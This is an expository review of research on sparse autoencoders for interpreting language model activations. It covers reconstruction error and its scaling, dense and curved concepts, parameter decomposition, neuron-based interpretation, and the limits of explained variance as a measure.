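A finding from Anthropic shows why this view is plausible. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the SAE had latents for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. The simplest explanation is that the dictionary had no room for the rest, in which case a larger one should include them.

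### Faults and remedies

A large dictionary may have far fewer working latents than its size suggests. Some latents die, meaning that they stop activating during training and never recover, because training improves a latent only when it is active. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE were still alive. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents could die without precautions. They made two changes to prevent this. At the start of training, they gave each latent the same direction in the encoder as in the decoder, so that it responded to the pattern it would add to the reconstruction. They also added a small second objective that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remainder. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7%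 of latents were dead.

The sparsity penalty causes a separate problem, shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into one part that determines which latents are active and another that estimates their strengths, and applied the penalty only to the first. This removed the shrinkage, and the new SAEs needed about half as many active latents to match the fidelity of the old ones. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the gain came from better directions and only a small part from correcting the strengths, which suggests that the penalty had been distorting the dictionary itself.

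Even without a penalty, the encoder's strengths are not the best ones for reconstruction. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the latents that the encoder had selected for each activation, and searched for the strengths that gave the smallest error. In SAEs with the old penalty, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, which is consistent with shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the best strengths were not higher on average, but the search still reduced the error noticeably. Since the directions and the choice of latents stayed the same, some of a TopK SAE's remainder must come from errors in the encoder's strengths.

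Researchers could replace the encoder with a slower, more accurate search. Shi and colleagues describe an argument against this. The model's own layers can't run such a search either, so the search might find combinations that the model can't use. Nobody seems to have tested this.

TopK SAEs also waste latents by using the same number on every token. With k = 50, a comma gets as many as a word with several meanings. BatchTopK instead keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so one token might use 20 and another 80, as long as the average is 50. JumpReLU's thresholds also let the number vary.

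Two other designs improve the dictionary without necessarily shrinking the remainder. One of them, the Matryoshka SAE, addresses a problem called absorption. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The SAE can activate one fewer latent on "short" if the second also carries the information about the first letter. The first then fails to activate on that word and looks unreliable. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so general latents cannot rely on specialised ones to supply missing information. Shi and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B this cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while variance explained fell by two percentage points. A researcher who judged SAEs only by the size of the remainder would have rejected this improvement.

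End-to-end training changes the objective by inserting the reconstruction into the model and penalising the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones, so that training favours latents that affect the output. In the original study, this raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE that used the same number of latents. But SAEs trained only on the output learned different latents when the researchers retrained them from a new random start, which makes it harder to believe that the latents are the model's own concepts.

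### What larger dictionaries achieved

Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance at each of the three dictionary sizes they tried. Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as SAEs grow. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, they fitted the formula

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where L is the fraction of variance unexplained and C is the computing power spent on training the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. An SAE that used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would leave about 24% of the variance unexplained, and one that used ten times as much would leave 21%.

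There is good evidence that larger dictionaries find structure that is really there, and don't reduce the error simply because they have more directions to choose from. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as in the small model GPT-2. The error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04 on the noise, and to the power of about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations. Ten times as many latents would thus reduce the error by 9% on noise and, leaving aside any constant term, by 45% on real activations.

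GPT-4 still lost a good deal of its ability when the team inserted their 16-million-latent SAE. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The team had run out of compute before this SAE finished improving, so a fully trained one would have done somewhat better. But they used texts of only 64 tokens, which left out the later tokens that SAEs reconstruct less accurately.

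The main objection to the optimistic view comes from the constant 0.09 in the formula. If it is real, about 9% of the variance will remain unexplained however much compute goes into the SAE. Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can reconstruct anything, but their formula fitted much better with one. They suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be close to pure noise.

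A supporter can reply that the constant is an extrapolation far beyond any SAE yet trained, and that its value depends on how it is fitted. A second formula, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, gives a constant of roughly 0.27 × k^(−0.085), where k is the number of active latents. That is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. Both formulas describe SAEs on GPT-4 and should approach the same limit for a given k, but the second does not fall to 0.09 for any practical k. So the limit is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Shi and colleagues likewise describe the floor that Engels and colleagues fitted for another model as an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured.

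This reply weakens the case for a floor, but the remainder would still be hard to remove. Even if the constant were zero, halving the error at the rate in the first formula would take about 3,800 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. SAEs therefore have to improve considerably just to keep the remainder the same size as models grow.

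### Training on the right text

Training the SAE on more relevant text may reduce the remainder with less compute. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an SAE trained on a broad sample uses its latents for common, general patterns and has few left for any particular subject. They trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers as the text. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the same models' activations for general text. At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance, and inserting their reconstructions into the model raised its loss less.

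They then tested the remainder by fitting a linear map to predict it from the activation. If the map predicts it well, the SAE has probably missed directions that a better dictionary could include. The map predicted less of the remainder for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope, which suggests that the extra latents for medicine had captured much of what was missing.

This is strong evidence that part of the remainder depends on the training text, because the models were the same and the dictionaries were of similar size. But the comparison favoured the medical SAEs, which were tested on the kind of text they were trained on. That text was also unusually uniform, since about 183,000 of the examples came from medical entrance exams. The result does not show that training one such SAE per subject would cover everything a model does, and an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour would not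 know which subjects to choose. The remainder that was left was also harder to predict with a linear map, so adding more latents of the same sort may not capture it.

Training SAEs on unrepresentative text can also hide behaviour that matters for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on chat data had latents for a chat model's refusals, but SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text did not. An analyst who had only the SAEs trained on pretraining text might have concluded that refusal was part of an unexplained remainder.

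### Recent dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort since then to combine many of these remedies. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025 for all sizes of the Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have up to a million latents and use JumpReLU and Matryoshka training. The team trained some of them further on the model's predictions, and made versions for the chat models by further training on those models' own replies to users. Wider SAEs with more active latents reconstructed activations better, with little effect on how well another language model could describe the latents.

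Supporters of larger dictionaries would hope for these results. But McDougall and colleagues also wrote that they were less excited about research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs for practical tasks. They listed how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters, as an open problem. Their group's loss of enthusiasm is notable because it had developed some of the main remedies, but it is not evidence that better designs are impossible.

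Other recent results show that a larger dictionary does not always help. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at every layer of two Qwen3 models. On the outputs of attention layers in the smaller model, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. At one layer the larger dictionary also explained relatively little variance. The researchers suggest that it had split stable concepts into inconsistent fragments. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

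Some published SAEs leave almost no remainder. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports SAEs that explain 99.96% of the variance on a task in English and 99.65% on the same task in Chinese, with fewer than 300 active latents. However, these SAEs had 114,688 latents and were trained on at most 420,000 tokens from a narrow set of exercises. That is fewer than four tokens per latent, compared with about 2,500 for the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. An SAE trained on so little text could reach a high score partly by memorising it.

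A score can also be high mainly because the SAE reconstructs a single direction well. In some models one direction has most of the variance, so Delisle and Tan also measure the error outside it. If one direction had 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, a score of 99.65% would mean that the SAE had missed 35% of the remaining variance.

### How many latents should be active

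The easiest way to shrink the remainder is to let more latents be active at once. Researchers call the number of active latents L0 and usually treat it as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong directions.

When L0 is too low, a dictionary that mixes concepts can leave a much smaller remainder than the correct one. Suppose the directions of concepts A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. Both concepts are present on eight tokens out of ten, and A is present alone on the other two. With a latent for each concept, the SAE loses one of them whenever both are present, so the squared error is 1 on those tokens and 0.8 on average. If A's latent instead points halfway between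 A and B, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly and has an error of 0.5 when A is alone, so the average error falls to 0.1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five latents to be active, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

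Nobody knows the true concepts in real models, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. If many latents contain parts of the same concepts, their directions should resemble one another. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this resemblance rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a set of more than 100 tasks that test whether a few latents are enough to detect a given concept. Many released SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

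For these SAEs, the argument supports the optimistic view, since a higher L0 would both shrink the remainder and improve the latents. Above the correct L0, however, a smaller remainder may come with a worse dictionary.

The figure of 200 is approximate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, and at one layer of Gemma it was almost flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed, so one value may not suit them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built their artificial data on the assumption that every concept is a fixed direction, which is part of what proponents of the optimistic view need to show.

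Other researchers still recommend much lower L0 values. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30–60 for most people who want to find latents linked to a behaviour. The disagreement may come partly from the use of different tests. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to describe by simple patterns of words, but made it easier to find latents that matched known concepts. Both trends broke down when the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions.

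Gao and colleagues also tested how much of a good reconstruction they could explain. They described each latent in an SAE on GPT-2 by short patterns of words, predicted how strongly it would activate from these patterns alone, and ran GPT-2 on the reconstruction built from those predictions. At best, GPT-2 then predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token, but most of what the SAE reconstructed was still unexplained. The patterns were crude, and fuller descriptions would probably have done better.

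## The view that the remainder holds structure sparse dictionaries cannot express

Some researchers think part of the remainder cannot be written as a combination of a few directions in activation space, so even a larger dictionary would not capture it. Much of the evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who studied the remainder itself instead of trying to shrink it.

### Predicting the remainder

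Engels and colleagues took published SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the remainder from the activation with a linear regression, as O'Neill and colleagues later did for their medical SAEs:

e(x) ≈ Bx + b

The regression predicts the remainder from the activation, using the matrix B and the vector b that minimize the squared error. This works well if the SAE has only missed some directions. Suppose the activation is (3, 2), where each coordinate is a separate concept, and the dictionary contains only the first. The remainder is (0, 2), which B can copy from the activation. The regression does worse if the remainder depends on a threshold. If a latent outputs zero for strengths below 1, it leaves a remainder of 0.9 when the true strength is 0.9 and nothing when it is 1.1, and no straight line can fit that jump.

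They also tried to predict the squared length of the remainder. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions yᵢ, each either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is the sum of sᵢ² over the directions that are present. This equals the dot product of the vector with a = Σ sᵢyᵢ, so a linear formula predicts the squared length perfectly. If the squared length of a remainder is easy to predict linearly, the remainder probably consists largely of sparse, nearly perpendicular concepts.

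Shi and colleagues report that R², the share of variation a regression predicts, was 0.70 to 0.95 for the remainder's squared length and 0.15 to 0.72 for the remainder vector. The vector became harder to predict as dictionaries grew or used more active latents. Engels and colleagues tested some simpler explanations for why the remainder is predictable. The activation's length and the model's loss on the token predicted the remainder's size much less well than the full activation did, and so did the token's identity, except in the first few layers. Engels and colleagues also tested whether the regression was only correcting for shrinkage, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short. If so, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

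Engels and colleagues describe "about half" of the remainder vector as predictable. Shi and colleagues warn that the score is not a share of the total variance, because it averages the R² of each coordinate with equal weight, regardless of how much that coordinate varies. Suppose the remainder has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression predicts 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second. The average score is 0.5, but the regression predicts only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the 10 units of variance.

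### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues called the part they could predict the "linear error" and the rest the "nonlinear error". In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with the number of active latents held at about 60, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error as smaller ones. This was true even of individual tokens. At some earlier and later layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

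For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the formula

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

where N is the number of latents. It implies that a dictionary with 16,000 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, one with 131,000 leaves 25%, and one with a million leaves 22%. Like the constant in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, the 18.6% that would remain with infinitely many latents is an extrapolation.

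To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assumed that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts plus a dense part, which no small set of directions can represent. The remainder then has three sources:

e(x) = missing concepts + dense part + errors introduced by the SAE

Only the missing concepts have to shrink as the dictionary grows. The researchers suspected that the regression captures most of the missing concepts and the dense part, so the nonlinear error consists mainly of errors the SAE introduces. If so, the nonlinear error would reflect the SAE more than the model.

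They tested this method of separating the sources on artificial activations, which they made from an SAE's own reconstructions so that they knew every concept in them. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and noise to the SAE's output to imitate its errors. The regression's estimates correlated with the amounts of added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so it works only if real activations resemble the ones made from SAE reconstructions.

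Other experiments found smaller differences between the linear and nonlinear error. The researchers took an SAE with 16,000 latents, in which the two were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to describe. These differences fit the hypothesis, but a sparse dictionary still explained 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, which sparse dictionaries should not be able to express under the hypothesis.

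The nonlinear error also affected the model's predictions. When the researchers inserted the reconstruction with only one part of the remainder, the loss rose roughly in proportion to the size of the part they left out, whichever part that was.

They then replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose both the latents and their strengths, while keeping the number of active latents the same. This cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. If a poor encoder had been introducing most of the nonlinear error, a better one should have reduced it. The SAE could still be introducing it in other ways, for example if the directions in its dictionary are slightly wrong or if it uses too few of them at once.

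"Nonlinear error" is a misleading name for the error that this regression did not predict. Suppose two rare, equally common concepts, A and B, share one dimension, with A stored as positive numbers and B as negative ones, and the dictionary has a latent only for A. The remainder then equals the activation when the activation is negative, and is zero otherwise. The best linear regression predicts only about half the variance of this remainder, so the other half counts as nonlinear error. Yet B has its own fixed direction, and one more latent would remove the remainder. Such cases are probably common, because models have more concepts than dimensions. But if they made up most of the nonlinear error, it should have fallen as dictionaries grew, and it did not in the middle layers.

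### Dense signals

The dense part could be noise, but models also seem to use some signals on nearly every token. Many SAEs have latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed all the directions these latents covered from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

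Many of these latents have recognisable functions. Some track how far the token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. This information is nearly always useful for predicting the next token, so storing it sparsely would bring little benefit. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter. Deleting one pair of latents made the model's predictions more concentrated on a few tokens, so the pair seems to help control the confidence of those predictions.

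This is good evidence that dense signals exist, but the SAEs had already captured the ones that Sun and colleagues found. A dictionary can represent such signals if it keeps some latents active on most tokens, although this leaves fewer for everything else. Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so the SAE uses two dictionary entries for one line. The dense part that Engels and colleagues assumed is different, because no small set of directions could represent it. According to Shi and colleagues, this dense part is a proposed explanation, and nobody has identified one in a trained model.

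Some dense latents are hard to interpret even though the SAE has captured them. One pair of latents distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened each latent in turn while the model wrote, and another language model judged which latent's examples the new text resembled. The judge could not tell 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The latents may track whatever the current topic is, in which case no fixed description of their content would be correct.

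### Curved concepts

Some concepts vary continuously, and models often arrange their values along a curve. The days of the week, for example, lie on a loop. Suppose a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle and the dictionary can use only one latent at a time. The average error is then 6.5% of the variance with 7 evenly spaced latents, 1.7% with 14, and 0.4% with 28. If two latents can be active together, three evenly spaced ones reconstruct the circle perfectly. So curvature alone does not force a dictionary to leave a remainder, as Shi and colleagues also point out. But an analyst looking at 28 separate latents may not realise that they belong to a single loop.

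Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Because it receives only tokens, it has to keep count of the characters in the current line. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activations at an early layer. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. Changing the activation within only these six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

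In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten latents, each active over a range of counts such as 35–55, reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. The curve was more useful than the latents for explaining how the model then compares the current count with the width of the line. The count and the width each have a curve, and attention heads rotate one so that it lines up with the other when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Described in terms of latents, this simple operation becomes many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax".

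Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same problem across many concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including dates, ages, temperatures and colours. They trained SAEs of five designs and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The curves these concepts form in the model's activations also affected its output. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

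A dictionary could represent each curve with a small, fixed group of latents, one for each dimension the curve occupies, but none of the SAE designs did this. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt a curve from its best latents, the result kept improving long after the number of latents matched the number of dimensions. For the curve of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others that became active every ten years, for a particular last digit.

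The evidence on curved concepts therefore mostly concerns the part that SAEs reconstruct. If a researcher reports that an SAE explains 85% of the variance, that 85% includes these fragments, although nobody would discover the curve by reading them one by one. Some of the other 15% may come from curves that the dictionary approximated badly, but Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much.

### Concepts spread over layers

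An SAE is usually trained on only one layer, while the model may build up or store a concept across several. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which many of a crosscoder's latents contributed substantially at most layers. One would expect this if concepts were spread over layers, but also if the model computed a concept once and carried it forward unchanged.

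Some of the remainder at one layer comes from parts of the computation that dictionaries elsewhere have captured. Engels and colleagues predicted 6–10% of the remainder at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of earlier components. Cross-layer transcoders seem to help more. In the comparison that Shi and colleagues review, these transcoders raised the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through an error node from 37% to 61%, although shorter paths may account for much of this gain.

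As with curves, an SAE trained on one layer could still reconstruct that layer perfectly, even if it described only a fragment of the concept.

### Adapting dictionaries

Most of this evidence is compatible with the view that sparse dictionaries are enough. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstructions must have preserved the shape of the curves, so the remaining task is to work out which latents belong together. They looked for pairs of latents that were active together more or less often than their links to other latents could explain. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

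Gurnee and colleagues' study is also partly a success for dictionaries. They first tried to find the counting mechanism without one and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They learned from the latents which quantities to study. Once they had found the curve, they could describe it with a formula, but this took a lot of work and would be harder for a concept with no obvious numerical scale.

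Another response is to change what the dictionary assumes about the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each design can detect only concepts with certain shapes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot single out a concept surrounded by others. A TopK SAE reconstructs a concept badly if the concept has more dimensions than the SAE's fixed number of active latents. In their own design, SpaDE, each latent responds to how close the activation is to a particular point, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE found concepts that the other designs missed, but they tested it only on artificial data, a small model of formal languages and an image model.

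Engels and colleagues suggested handling the dense part with a channel of a few dimensions that is always active alongside the sparse latents. This would probably reduce the remainder and leave more latents for sparse concepts. But an analyst would still have to explain the channel's contents, which would be the kind of dense mixture that dictionaries were meant to avoid.

These changes all assume that adding concepts together, or making one stronger, does not change what they mean. Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024 that most of their methods would need little change if concepts had several dimensions, but that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found behaviour that violates the assumption. A single vector, added to the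 activations at four different strengths, made a language model perform four different tasks. Hewitt also found two vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one.

An SAE would treat the four strengths as different amounts of one concept. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiment shows how a model can respond to an artificial input rather than how it normally stores concepts. The result is a stronger argument against trusting interventions than against the dictionaries.

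### Splitting the weights

Other researchers propose to stop decomposing activations altogether. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that SAEs and transcoders imitate a network with formulas of a different kind, so their parts don't correspond to the weights that do the computing. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or whether an explanation will still hold on different text. They split each weight matrix W into simple pieces instead:

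W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece measures its input's component along v_c and adds that amount of u_c to the output. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. The network should need only a few of them on any one input.

The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the output with only a few of them on each input, and to be as simple as possible. The method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute and made the method more robust, partly by removing random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces during training. The 2026 version searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

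Removing all the unnecessary pieces at once would be too weak a test. Suppose a decomposition contains two spurious pieces that cancel each other exactly. Removing both changes nothing, so the decomposition looks correct, but removing only one changes the output. A search for the most harmful combination of pieces to remove would find this flaw.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, it gave more accurate outputs at the same sparsity, its pieces were about as easy to interpret, and it split concepts into fragments less often. It also worked on attention layers, where a piece typically spanned several heads. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

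This still leaves a remainder, Δ, which is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces leave out. Researchers obtain it by subtraction, just as they obtain e(x). The output also changes somewhat when they remove the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, so a computation on a curve will usually need several pieces, which researchers then have to group. The model was also almost 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear how well the method will work at the sizes where safety matters most.

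### Returning to neurons

The simplest alternative to a sparse dictionary is to use the network's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace circuits. If neurons are also understandable, there is less reason to train a dictionary and accept its errors.

Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model that seemed to spread the concept of a car over several unrelated dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron combines those dog neurons to recover the car. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy for people to interpret, but 99–100% were after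 ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

Cammarata also thinks many neurons look mixed because nobody has seen how they developed. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the time. Cammarata treats the figures as a rough guide.

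Parameter decomposition provides some independent support. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' method found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. Linsefors still expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. If that is right, understanding every neuron would still leave open how later layers separate the overlapping concepts that neurons write there.

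A description that uses every neuron has no reconstruction error, but only by definition, like the zero productivity residual that Denison described. The important measure is how much someone can predict from the explanations of the neurons, and by that measure the description still leaves something unexplained.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activity token by token and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that such a test could undo. So the descriptions missed about a quarter of the effect, even where they worked best.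 Weak activations are harder to describe, and although each matters less, there are many more of them.

A description can also be accurate about when a neuron is active but omit what it does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention John, so anyone who relied on that description would have missed what these uses have in common.

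Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-2 showed that descriptions of SAE latents have the same weaknesses as descriptions of neurons. An SAE also leaves a remainder, so using neurons instead avoids that second source of error. But a supporter of dictionaries can reply that the number of neurons to describe per token rises steeply with model size, and that a good dictionary may represent the same activity with fewer parts.

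Both approaches also depend on the text researchers examine. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection to the work on neurons and points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. Tigges and colleagues themselves report a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use connected with tornadoes. A researcher whose sample contained no text about tornadoes would have described the neuron incompletely, and the reconstruction error would not have revealed the omission.

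## The view that explained variance is the wrong measure

Optimists and critics of sparse dictionaries both tend to judge them by how much variance they explain, but other researchers object to this measure. Economists had a theory that justified weighting capital and labour by their shares of income, but there is no similar reason to expect a direction's variance to show how much it affects the model's predictions.

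For a small error e in an activation, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is approximately

D ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Squared error would be proportional to this only if the model were equally sensitive to all directions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and a sensitivity of 0.001, while another has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. A dictionary that misses a tenth of the variance in the first direction has an FVU of 9.9% and causes a divergence of about 0.005. One that misses the second direction completely has an FVU of only 1% but causes a divergence of 0.05, which is ten times as much damage.

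### One direction with most of the variance

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first. Researchers call these massive activations. Early MLP layers produce them, and they make later attention heads attend to those tokens. The tokens seem to serve as a default target when a head has no useful information to move.

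Massive activations can dominate the variance even when they are rare. If one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have zero, the variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If all the other coordinates together have a variance of 100, this one accounts for 99% of the total. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layers of ten models.

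Let w be that direction's share. The total FVU is then a weighted average:

FVU_total = w × FVU_along + (1 − w) × FVU_outside

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_outside ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

The formula is an approximation, and it would overstate the error outside the direction if the SAE made large errors along it. In the models that Delisle and Tan measured, it was accurate to within 0.2%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.99888 and the total FVU was 0.00037, so the formula gives 0.00037/0.00112 = 33%. The SAE therefore missed about a third of the variance outside the direction, even though it explained 99.96% of the total variance.

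The table compares five of their models. The last column is the rise in loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Model | Variance in one direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside that direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
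| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Of the nine SAEs with reported figures, Qwen's explained the largest share of total variance and Gemma-2-9B's the smallest. Outside the dominant direction, Qwen's explained the smallest share. It also harmed its model more than Gemma's did, although Gemma's total FVU was 180 times as large. But the share explained outside the dominant direction doesn't reliably predict harm either. Pythia-70M's SAE had the smallest remainder there, yet it caused the second-largest rise in loss. These comparisons are rough, since models also differ in how much they depend on the replaced layer.

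The dominant direction is useful to the model. Delisle and Tan studied 141 latents in Qwen that were partly aligned with it. Deleting only what these latents contributed along the direction raised the loss by 6.1, while deleting what they contributed in other directions raised it by 0.7. The high score is misleading because this direction is easy to reconstruct, and an SAE that reconstructs it well may still do badly on everything else.

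### Training without that direction

Delisle and Tan also subtracted each activation's component along the dominant direction, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the exact component back before running the rest of the model. In Qwen, the unexplained share outside the direction fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the rise in loss shrank from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the unexplained share fell by only 0.8–4.9% of its previous value.

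The improvement probably came from latents that the SAE no longer needed for the dominant direction. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for three models, including Qwen, had each used about 63 of their 64 active latents for that direction. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's SAE still used about 27 latents for it, compared with three or fewer for the other two, which may explain why Qwen's improved most.

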